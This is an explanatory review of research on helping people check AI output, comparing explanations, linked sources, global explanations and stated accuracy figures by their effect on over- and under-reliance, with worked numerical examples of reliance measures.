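# Helping users check AI output: accuracy statements, prompts to verify and checkpoints, compared with explanations

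## What overseeing AI output requires, and how reliance is measured

Human oversight of AI output means judging whether an answer, a summary or a piece of code from an AI system is right, and deciding whether to accept, check or reject it. For a long time, designers mainly helped users do this by offering explanations of why the system gave an output, such as a written rationale or a display of the inputs that influenced it most. Researchers still usually compare other kinds of help with explanations. These alternatives include figures for how often a system is right, probabilities for single answers, steps that make people think before they accept advice, reminders to verify, marks on doubtful passages, descriptions of where a system tends to fail, and requests for approval before an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) goes ahead. Here, "support" means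 any such feature, including explanations. A support is useful to the extent that it helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for earlier court decisions that support an argument. The chatbot lists ten, each with the names of the parties, a court, a year and a summary, but one of the ten does not exist, and nothing in the wording sets it apart. The lawyer can paste the list into the brief, look up all ten, look up only the ones the argument depends on, ask the chatbot again, or do the research by hand. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawyer who cited non-existent cases in court. The invented decision is a confident error, meaning a wrong output given with no sign of doubt or with high stated confidence.

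### Monitoring and control

Psychologists would call what the lawyer has to do monitoring and control. Nelson and Narens (1990) used these terms in a theory of how people know their own memory, which divides thinking into two levels. At the object level people perceive, remember and decide, and at the meta level they keep a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, such as the feeling of not having understood a page. Control runs from the meta level back down, as when the reader then rereads the page. Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson later applied both terms to reasoning.

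For someone using an AI answer, monitoring means judging how likely the answer is to be right, and control means deciding on that basis whether to accept it, check it, redo the work or hand it to someone else. Control depends on monitoring, because a lawyer who feels sure of an AI answer has no reason to open even a good legal database to check it.

*The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that produce text, code or images. It compares the user to a manager with a team. The manager has to know the goal, split it into tasks, judge what comes back, and decide which jobs to delegate. Users of generative AI face the same demands when they write a prompt, evaluate the output, and decide whether a job suits the AI.

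Evaluation is harder than it looks because people judge correctness partly by cues that have little to do with it, such as fluency, the ease with which they process information. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated answers as more correct when the answers appeared sooner after the question. In another, faster online searches made people more confident that they would remember what they had found. A chatbot produces long, smooth text within seconds, so it may raise users' confidence both in the text and in their own ability to judge it. Ackerman found that the longer people spent on a reasoning problem, the less confident they needed to be before answering, even when they were free to reply "I don't know". Checking a long report is also slow, so users may likewise settle for less confidence in their judgment of it.

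These are extrapolations, because the experiments on fluency and effort did not involve generative AI, and Tankelevitch and colleagues list the effects of speed, length and polish on checking as open questions. They also cite a chess study with an older kind of AI, in which players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on the advice, but their confidence in the AI did not. This finding casts doubt on any support that only describes the AI.

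### How well people judge answers they reached with AI

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, measured monitoring directly. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. Participants had ChatGPT, running the GPT-4o model of May 2024, in a window beside each problem and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence in every answer on a 100-step slider and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

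On average they got 12.98 problems right but believed they had got 16.50. An earlier sample of 3,543 people had averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI. The gain over the earlier sample and the overestimate were each about 3.5 points, although Fernandes and colleagues round the first to three and the second to four.

ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, slightly more than the people using it. When asked how they had worked, 145 of the 246 participants gave answers that the researchers classed as heavy trust, meaning they copied the question into ChatGPT and accepted its answer. Participants also estimated ChatGPT's score at 17.74, about four points too high, so they may have misjudged their own scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT.

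The slider ratings are more informative about oversight. Mean confidence was 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues summarise this separation with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person gave more confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The participants averaged 0.62, and 36 of them did no better than guessing. A lawyer whose confidence was no better a guide than the average participant's, and who looked up only the citations that felt doubtful, would miss many false ones.

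Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. People who expect to get 16.5 of 20 problems right and get 13 are badly calibrated. Discrimination is the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A person can have one without the other. For example, someone who reports 65% confidence on each of 20 problems and gets 13 right is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence is the same for the right answers as for the wrong ones.

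A second study by Fernandes and colleagues makes it doubtful that the AI caused the overestimate. Its 452 participants were promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates, and one group worked without AI. People with ChatGPT scored 13.31 and estimated 17.13, while people without it scored 9.71 and estimated 13.62. The AI users solved more problems, but both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants instead underestimated their score on a six-question final test. They did so by 0.93 of a question in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group that had AI and no other help, and the conditions did not differ reliably. Whether people over- or underestimate themselves therefore seems to depend on the task. Participants' confidence separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than in the LSAT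 study, but still imperfectly, with an AUC of 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group that had only AI.

### Measures of reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when its output is better than one's own judgment and not following it when it is worse. Over-reliance is accepting output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right and would have helped. Reliance is what a person does with the output, while trust is an attitude. Trust matters because it can affect reliance, but a person can trust a system highly and still reject a particular answer, or distrust it and have no choice but to use it.

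Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and found no agreed measure. Sixteen of the experiments report the share of final decisions that were correct, 13 report over-reliance and only 8 report under-reliance. Even the basic definitions differ, for example in how they treat a user who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong. Ten studies follow what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts this as over-reliance, although the advice may have changed nothing. Another ten follow an "appropriateness" view, which excludes the case because neither the user nor the AI had the right answer. The remaining two consider whether the technology pushed the person toward a better or a worse result, and classify the case as detrimental reliance.

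The second of these views gives the measures that matter most for the comparison of supports. It looks only at disagreements, since nobody can tell whether a user who already agreed with the AI was relying on it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, define three quantities for advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots:

- Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of good advice that users follow.
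- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of bad advice that users resist.
- The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) is RLR / (1 − RSR), the rate at which users follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice.

An ARR of 1 means that users follow good and bad advice equally often. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) also uses RSR, calls the first measure RAIR, and adds the share of disagreements that end in a correct final answer.

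These measures of reliance require users to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review collect this initial answer. Bo and colleagues did so partly to get paid online participants to engage with the problem at all, and they warn that showing the question and advice together can inflate over-reliance. Most people don't write down an answer before they open a chatbot, so these experiments may show users being more careful than usual.

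On multiple-choice problems with five options, the user and the AI can choose different wrong answers. Bo and colleagues count advice as bad whenever it would not improve the user's answer, so a user who keeps one wrong answer when the AI suggests another is scored as correctly self-reliant. RSR can therefore rise without any increase in right answers. The measures also fit generative AI poorly, as Raees and Papangelis point out, because researchers developed them for tasks with a fixed correct answer and a choice between accepting and rejecting the advice. For example, the lawyer's list of nine real decisions and one invented one is neither good nor bad advice as a whole.

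### Wariness and discrimination: a worked example

The following numbers are invented. A user and an AI disagree on 100 questions. The AI is right on 80 of them and the user is right on the other 20. Without support, the user follows the AI on 72 of the 80 questions where it is right and on 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. Support A makes the user warier of all the AI's advice, while Support B makes the user better at recognizing which advice is wrong. The last row shows the results for a user who always follows the AI.

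| | Good advice followed (of 80) | Bad advice followed (of 20) | RLR | RSR | ARR | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 72 | 14 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 78 |
| Support A | 56 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 66 |
| Support B | 70 | 6 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 2.92 | 84 |
| Always follow | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 80 |

The final column adds the good advice followed to the bad advice resisted, so without support it is 72 + 6 = 78. Support A cuts over-reliance from 14 cases to 10, which would look like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance. The ratio also improves, from 1.29 to 1.40. Yet the user gets 12 fewer answers right, because they avoid four errors but fail to follow 16 more pieces of good advice. Neither lower over-reliance nor a higher ARR proves that decisions have improved.

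The ratio misleads because it can be high even when a user rejects most of the AI's good answers. A user who followed just 8 of the 80 good answers and 1 of the 20 bad ones would have an ARR of 2.0 but would be right only 27 times out of 100. The user who always follows the AI has the worst ratio in the table but is right more often than both the unsupported user and the user with Support A. Only the user with Support B does better.

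Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two effects. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted decisions. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person distinguishes signal from noise, and the criterion is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes. For advice, d′ = z(RLR) − z(1 − RSR), where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. d′ is 0.76 without support, 0.52 with Support A and 1.67 with Support B. Both supports make users require more evidence before accepting advice. Support A also makes them slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, although the ARR shows an improvement.

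Whether general wariness helps depends on how often the AI is right when it and the user disagree. Support A lowers RLR by 0.20 and raises RSR by 0.20, so it leaves accuracy unchanged when the AI is right in exactly half of the disagreements. If the AI were right in only 20 of the 100 disagreements, Support A would raise the user's right answers from 42 to 54. If it were right in 95, Support A would lower them from 87 to 69. This is a reason to be careful with experiments that show people far more wrong advice than they would get in practice. Bo and colleagues sampled right and wrong advice at equal rates, and they caution that the resulting accuracy does not indicate how well people and LLMs perform together in real work.

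Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use this distinction to divide a user's losses into two parts. They compare the user with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and picks the one more likely to be right. They then require the ideal decision-maker to follow the AI exactly as often as the user did. The resulting drop in score is the loss from relying too much or too little. The remaining gap between the constrained ideal and the user is the loss from poor discrimination. If the ideal decision-maker in the invented example could always tell which answer is right, it would score 100. The unsupported user follows the AI 86 times and scores 78. An ideal decision-maker required to follow the AI 86 times would take all 80 good answers and 6 bad ones, for a score of 94. The user therefore loses 6 points to excess reliance and 16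 to poor discrimination. The two losses are 14 and 20 for Support A, and 4 and 12 for Support B. An ideal decision-maker limited to the evidence on the page could not reach 100, so the total loss would be smaller.

Guo and colleagues ran this analysis on an earlier LSAT experiment in which Bansal and colleagues had tested several kinds of explanation. Bansal and colleagues had found that the explanations did not improve decisions, and suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but correcting this would have improved their decisions very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either source.

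In other settings, people are too cautious about AI advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. That gives an ARR of 1.7, better than the unsupported user in the table. But the AI was right in about 62% of those disagreements, while people ended up right in only about half, so they would have done better by always siding with the AI. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are too poor at telling good advice from bad and also use advice too little. They propose having the person and the AI judge separately and calling in a second person when they differ. In their calculations, this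 raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over ordinary advice but required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases.

People can also shift toward accepting advice in general, and explanations seem able to cause this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Appropriate reliance rose overall, which supported the researchers' prediction about explanations. But the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the researchers warn against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart.

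## Explanations and sources: an experiment with 308 users of a language model

When chatbots answer a factual question, they usually add a paragraph of supporting detail by default, and some also add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured separately how the explanation and the links affect reliance.

Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean the supporting detail in an answer. This detail gives reasons why the answer is correct, which may have little to do with how the model produced it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making models understandable, often expect an explanation to describe the model's own workings. Many of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed, especially those who knew little about language models, also thought ChatGPT's paragraphs described how it worked.

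### What people used to judge ChatGPT's answers

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT with GPT-4o over video calls in June 2024. Each person thought aloud while working on a general factual question, a question about health or law, and a mathematics problem. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but could not search the web themselves.

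ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13, and participants accepted the wrong answer in nine of those. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

Participants then repeated the tasks with a list of suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. The extra conversation changed participants' confidence more often than their answers. Only three of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right, while confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

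Some participants did catch errors, usually by noticing a contradiction or opening a source. One asked whether Tesla had introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, and the participant kept asking about each date until they had the right answer. Another accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board, then opened a source and found that ChatGPT had used the wrong board size. Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT answered incorrectly, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. These counts are only suggestive because the study had just 16 participants, but the researchers drew from them three features to test on a larger scale: explanations, sources and inconsistencies.

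### The experiment

In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, which is worse than guessing. They registered the design and analysis in advance.

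Each question came with a prepared response from "Theta", a fictional language model. The response was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions. Half of Theta's answers were therefore wrong, but nobody told the participants this or gave them feedback. The explanations came from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. All the sources were real and relevant.

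The main measure was whether the participant's final answer matched Theta's. Participants did not answer before seeing Theta's response, so agreement does not always mean that they relied on it. Someone who guessed would agree with Theta half the time.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Final answers right | Projected, if Theta were right 90% of the time |
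|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The projection assumes that people would treat right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment.

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the questions chosen had wrong answers that most people found plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong, but Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between the two increases. Participants saw no difference in quality between explanations of right and wrong answers, rating how well Theta justified them at 5.52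 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65% to 28%.

Sources, by contrast, lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right answers by 6.2. The rise was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was, so sources helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers when they had sources (1.39 minutes instead of 0.89). Afterwards, 45 of them wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when a source contradicted it.

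However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and people used the links in only about a quarter of the cases where they had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and ignored them and 19.5% when there were none. Those who opened sources may simply have been more careful people. In the earlier video calls, where a researcher was watching, people opened sources in 64% of cases.

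The third feature, inconsistency, arose unplanned in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, which contradicted themselves. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Some of this gap may come from differences between the questions, since only three had self-contradictory explanations.

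The value of explanations, like that of general wariness, depends on how often the system is right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants did best with sources alone. If Theta were right 90% of the time, they would do best with both sources and explanations, because the explanations would lead them to accept many more right answers. At the rates in the table, sources alone are better only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. Current chatbots are right far more often than that on most factual questions, so explanations could raise the number of right answers even though they make errors harder to catch. But at 90% accuracy, people who always agreed with Theta would get 90% right, more than with any version of the response. The projected gain comes from people accepting more answers, right or wrong, so explanations would hinder someone whose job is to find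 the 10% that are wrong.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why explanations so often fail to expose errors. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user can check this only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check it much faster by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

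Most explanations in the research literature instead show which inputs influenced the model, for example by highlighting the words in a film review that led it to classify the review as positive. Even if the model did respond to the highlighted praise for the special effects, the review may still end in disappointment, so the reader has to read all of it to check the classification. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to check an answer about where he was born.

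On this theory, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing when the reasoning behind it is believable. It can also reveal bad reasoning behind a right answer, and the user may then reject the answer and have to solve the problem from scratch.

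Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether the person and the AI together did better than either did alone, which researchers call complementary performance. In 21 cases the pair did not. In three the pair did, but also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. In the remaining five cases the explanations did produce complementary performance, and Fok and Weld classify only these five as allowing verification. However, they classified the explanations after the results were public, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

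The later results for Theta fit the theory fairly well. Most of Theta's explanations supported one claim with other claims that the reader could not check, while a link gave the reader a way to check them. The explanation about Brazil was an exception because it contained the figures needed to refute it.

Fok and Weld also question whether every accepted error should count as over-reliance. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time using an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is clearly sensible, even in the rare case where it is wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the person or the AI was more likely to be right, given what the person knew beforehand. Kim and colleagues told participants that Theta used technology similar to ChatGPT's, but not that half its answers were wrong. A participant who knew nothing about the subject could reasonably have followed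 it every time.

### The maze experiments

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects over-reliance, in five studies with 731 people. They treat over-reliance as a choice, whereas many researchers had attributed it to biases that are hard to avoid. In their account, people weigh the effort of doing the task or checking the AI against what they gain from a right answer. If checking takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, an explanation gives them no reason to check.

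Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilots. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The highlighted path had no detectable effect on over-reliance in the small and medium mazes. In the large mazes it reduced over-reliance (estimated effect 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, 95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). It also raised accuracy in the large mazes, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The path saves little work in a small maze, which is quick to solve without help, but following it through a large maze is much faster than solving the maze unaided.

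The researchers then replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). These described the same route, but readers had to trace it through the maze square by square. People with the written directions relied on wrong suggestions more than people with the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made errors easier to see, and none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people rarely follow an AI when they can see that it is wrong.

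Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find how much participants would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. So people valued an explanation more when it saved them more effort.

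These studies are strong evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and they suggest why so many earlier experiments found no such effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that in the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, reading the AI's argument may have taken as much effort as solving the problem. But the maze explanations made the fault in every wrong suggestion obvious, and few real explanations do that. A chatbot can describe an invented court decision in a paragraph with no obvious fault, so a lawyer still has to look the case up.

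### Retrieved passages and model-written explanations

Two studies from 2026 examine how much effort it takes to check text written by language models. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people tables of facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. Participants marked each entry as correct or incorrect. One group received the full article, another received the three paragraphs that best matched the entry according to a standard search method, and a third received an explanation written by a language model.

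| | Full article | Retrieved passages | Model-written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The explanations saved the most time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not significant. But the group with explanations accepted 86.5% of the entries, although only about 70% were right. The last two rows imply that this group accepted about 98% of the correct entries and caught only about 40% of the wrong ones. People with the full article caught about 74% of the wrong entries, and people with retrieved passages about 81%, although they also rejected about one correct entry in six. The explanations did the most harm on entries that summarized or combined information from several parts of the article. For short facts such as a location, the three groups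 were about equally accurate.

The design probably made the explanations look less helpful than they could be. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain why it thought the entry was correct or not, but they had instructed that AI to justify the entry. It still sometimes explained why a wrong entry was wrong, but often it defended the entry, and participants had reason to take this defence for an independent check. Participants also had no access to the article. A model instructed to look for errors, or to argue both sides, might have helped more. Still, a chatbot that supports its own answer with a fluent paragraph does much the same as the AI in this experiment.

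In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure whether a model's justifications help readers spot errors. A rater first judges whether each answer is right without seeing the justification. The answers fall into four groups, based on whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. A rater who sees the justifications then judges the answers. The score is this rater's average accuracy across the four groups, so a score of 1 means every judgment was correct. Because each group counts equally, a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5 even if the model is right 90% of the time.

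Most raters were language models, since human judgments are expensive to collect. To see whether such raters behave like people, Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The language models agreed with the students moderately well. The justifications did not help the students, who judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them.

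More accurate models did not score higher on verifiability. Training raised one small model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 56 percentage points, but its verifiability score barely changed. One step of that training, which adjusts a model toward answers people prefer, made its wrong answers harder to catch. Among the wrong answers that raters had at first accepted, the share they caught after reading the justification fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all justifications more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest verifiability scores. This may be partly because a stronger model's few remaining errors are on harder problems, where any justification is difficult to check.

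Rewriting the justifications in a different style or adding words that expressed the model's confidence did not raise the scores, but two other methods did. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with other solutions it had generated and rewrote the justification to point out any inconsistencies. For factual questions, the rewrite drew on an external fact check. These methods reveal contradictions and add evidence from outside the model, the same kinds of information that helped people judge Theta's answers.

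### Explaining the system instead of the answer

The explanations so far concern single answers, whereas a global explanation describes how a system works in general. The best evidence on global explanations comes from people deciding which tasks to delegate. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments. For each apartment, the agents could keep their own prediction or delegate it to an AI, whose prediction they would see only at the end. In one of two conditions, agents first studied charts of how each of eight features, such as living space or year of construction, affected the AI's predicted prices. The control condition had no explanations.

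A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price. Agents without the charts overestimated their own success rate by 43.3 percentage points, and agents with them by 29.3. The gap was smaller with the charts because agents were less confident. Neither their accuracy nor their beliefs about the AI's accuracy changed significantly.

Agents who had seen the charts delegated 54% of the predictions, while the control group delegated 41%, and they chose better which ones to keep. Their average error on the apartments they kept was about €290,000, compared with €478,000 in the control group. The charts did not improve the predictions agents kept when they had to decide about delegation before seeing an apartment's details, so the improvement did not come from learning to price apartments from the charts. Over all apartments, the average error fell from about €335,000 to €184,000.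 The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, so even the agents who had seen the charts kept too many predictions.

In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance professionals (152 after exclusions) predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. The charts reduced overestimation from 11.8 to 4.2 points and raised the share of correct predictions from 63.2% to 66.0%. This time von Zahn and colleagues also measured confidence for each loan. People who had seen the charts were less confident about all loans, but especially about hard ones, which people usually got wrong. The gap in confidence between easy and hard loans grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points. The charts therefore improved discrimination as well as calibration, but the gap in confidence was still much smaller than the gap in accuracy, which was about 81% on easy loans and 46% on hard ones.

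Confidence fell mainly among people who said the AI's reasoning differed from their own. A loan officer who sees that the AI gives weight to something she has ignored may begin to doubt her judgment in such cases. People in both experiments started out overconfident, so it is unclear whether the charts would help people who already judge themselves accurately or underestimate themselves. Some participants became too cautious about loans they would have predicted correctly.

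Global explanations therefore inform a different judgment from the one Theta's users had to make. A rationale for a single answer arrives with the answer and can make it more persuasive, whereas the charts came before any answer and could not make a particular wrong prediction look right. The charts helped people judge themselves, but participants had no AI predictions to inspect when they decided, so these experiments do not show that global explanations help people recognize wrong outputs. Global explanations are also hard to transfer to chatbots, which have no short list of inputs whose effects would fit on eight charts.

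### Results across many experiments

Individual experiments have found clear benefits from explanations, as the title of *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) indicates. In a 2026 LSAT study, described in the section on probabilities, explanations helped more than probabilities did. The average benefit is much smaller. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people with AI advice and explanations did better than people without help, but that gain could come entirely from the advice. In comparisons covering 7,706 participants, people with advice and explanations did little better than people with the same kind of advice alone.

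Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average gain. Haag compared explanations that show influential inputs, give similar examples, or describe what would have changed the output, and found no significant difference among them. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's theory, since any of the three can be easy or hard to check depending on the task. The meta-analysis does not cover chatbots' written rationales, so it provides little direct evidence about them.

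*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence accounted for when the pairs did well. The results depended more on the task, with losses in decision-making and better results in creating content. They also depended on relative ability, as pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI alone and to lose when the AI was better.

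## Stating how accurate the system is: experiments from 2019 to 2026

Whether a person gains from working with an AI depends partly on which one is more accurate, and users often don't know. Designers can give them a stated accuracy, which is how often the system is right overall or on a kind of task. This takes one sentence, whereas an explanation has to accompany every answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how knowing an AI's accuracy can help a user. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and the user is right on 65%. If their errors are unrelated, then out of 100 questions both are right on 52, only the AI on 28, only the user on 13, and neither on 7. They disagree on 41 questions, and the AI is right on 28 of those. A user who knows both percentages can work out that siding with the AI in every disagreement is best, which gives 80 right answers instead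 of the 65 the user would get alone. Siding with the AI in only 80% of disagreements, picked at random, would give 77.

However, the user still doesn't know which fifth of the AI's answers is wrong. Someone who picked the right answer in every disagreement would score 93, and knowing the AI's overall accuracy doesn't help the user gain the 13 points between 80 and 93. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, stated accuracy can reduce the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little, but not the loss from poor discrimination.

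Users also need to know their own accuracy, and participants in the LSAT study by Fernandes and colleagues overestimated theirs. A user who is right 65% of the time but believes they are right 85% of the time would conclude from the same figure for the AI's accuracy that it has little to offer.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with 3,793 online workers in the United States. For each of 40 real speed dates, participants predicted whether one of the two people wanted a second date. They first read basic facts about the pair, what that person valued in a partner, and how that person had rated the other on qualities such as sincerity and ambition. After making their prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The model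 was of a kind common before chatbots and gave only a yes-or-no answer.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw the same 40 speed dates with the same predictions. Some received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies and used dates on which all four made the same predictions. After 20 dates, all participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

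The more informative of the two behavioural measures is how often people switched to the model's prediction after first disagreeing with it. During the first 20 dates, people who read a figure of 90% or 95% switched more often than those who read 60%, 70% or no figure. The figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching before participants saw the scores and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

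In every group, people switched more often after they saw the scores, even if they had read that the model was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so nearly everyone had a reason to follow it more. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it fits the example above, in which the user needs to know both accuracy rates.

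The other two experiments varied how well the model performed during the first 20 dates. In the second, when the model got all 20 right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more afterwards than people who had read 60%. When it got only 55% right, the two groups no longer differed reliably. In the third experiment, people followed the model more after a better performance, whatever accuracy they had read. The stated figure still had an effect after the model got 55% right, perhaps because the researchers compared figures of 50% and 90%, which are further apart than 60% and 90%.

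People can reasonably trust their own observations over a figure from a test on other data, since a system may perform worse in use than in testing. But 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is right 80% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting 14 or fewer of 20 cases right, so some users would wrongly conclude that it is much worse than stated. Yin and colleagues warn designers about this and recommend showing how uncertain such small samples are.

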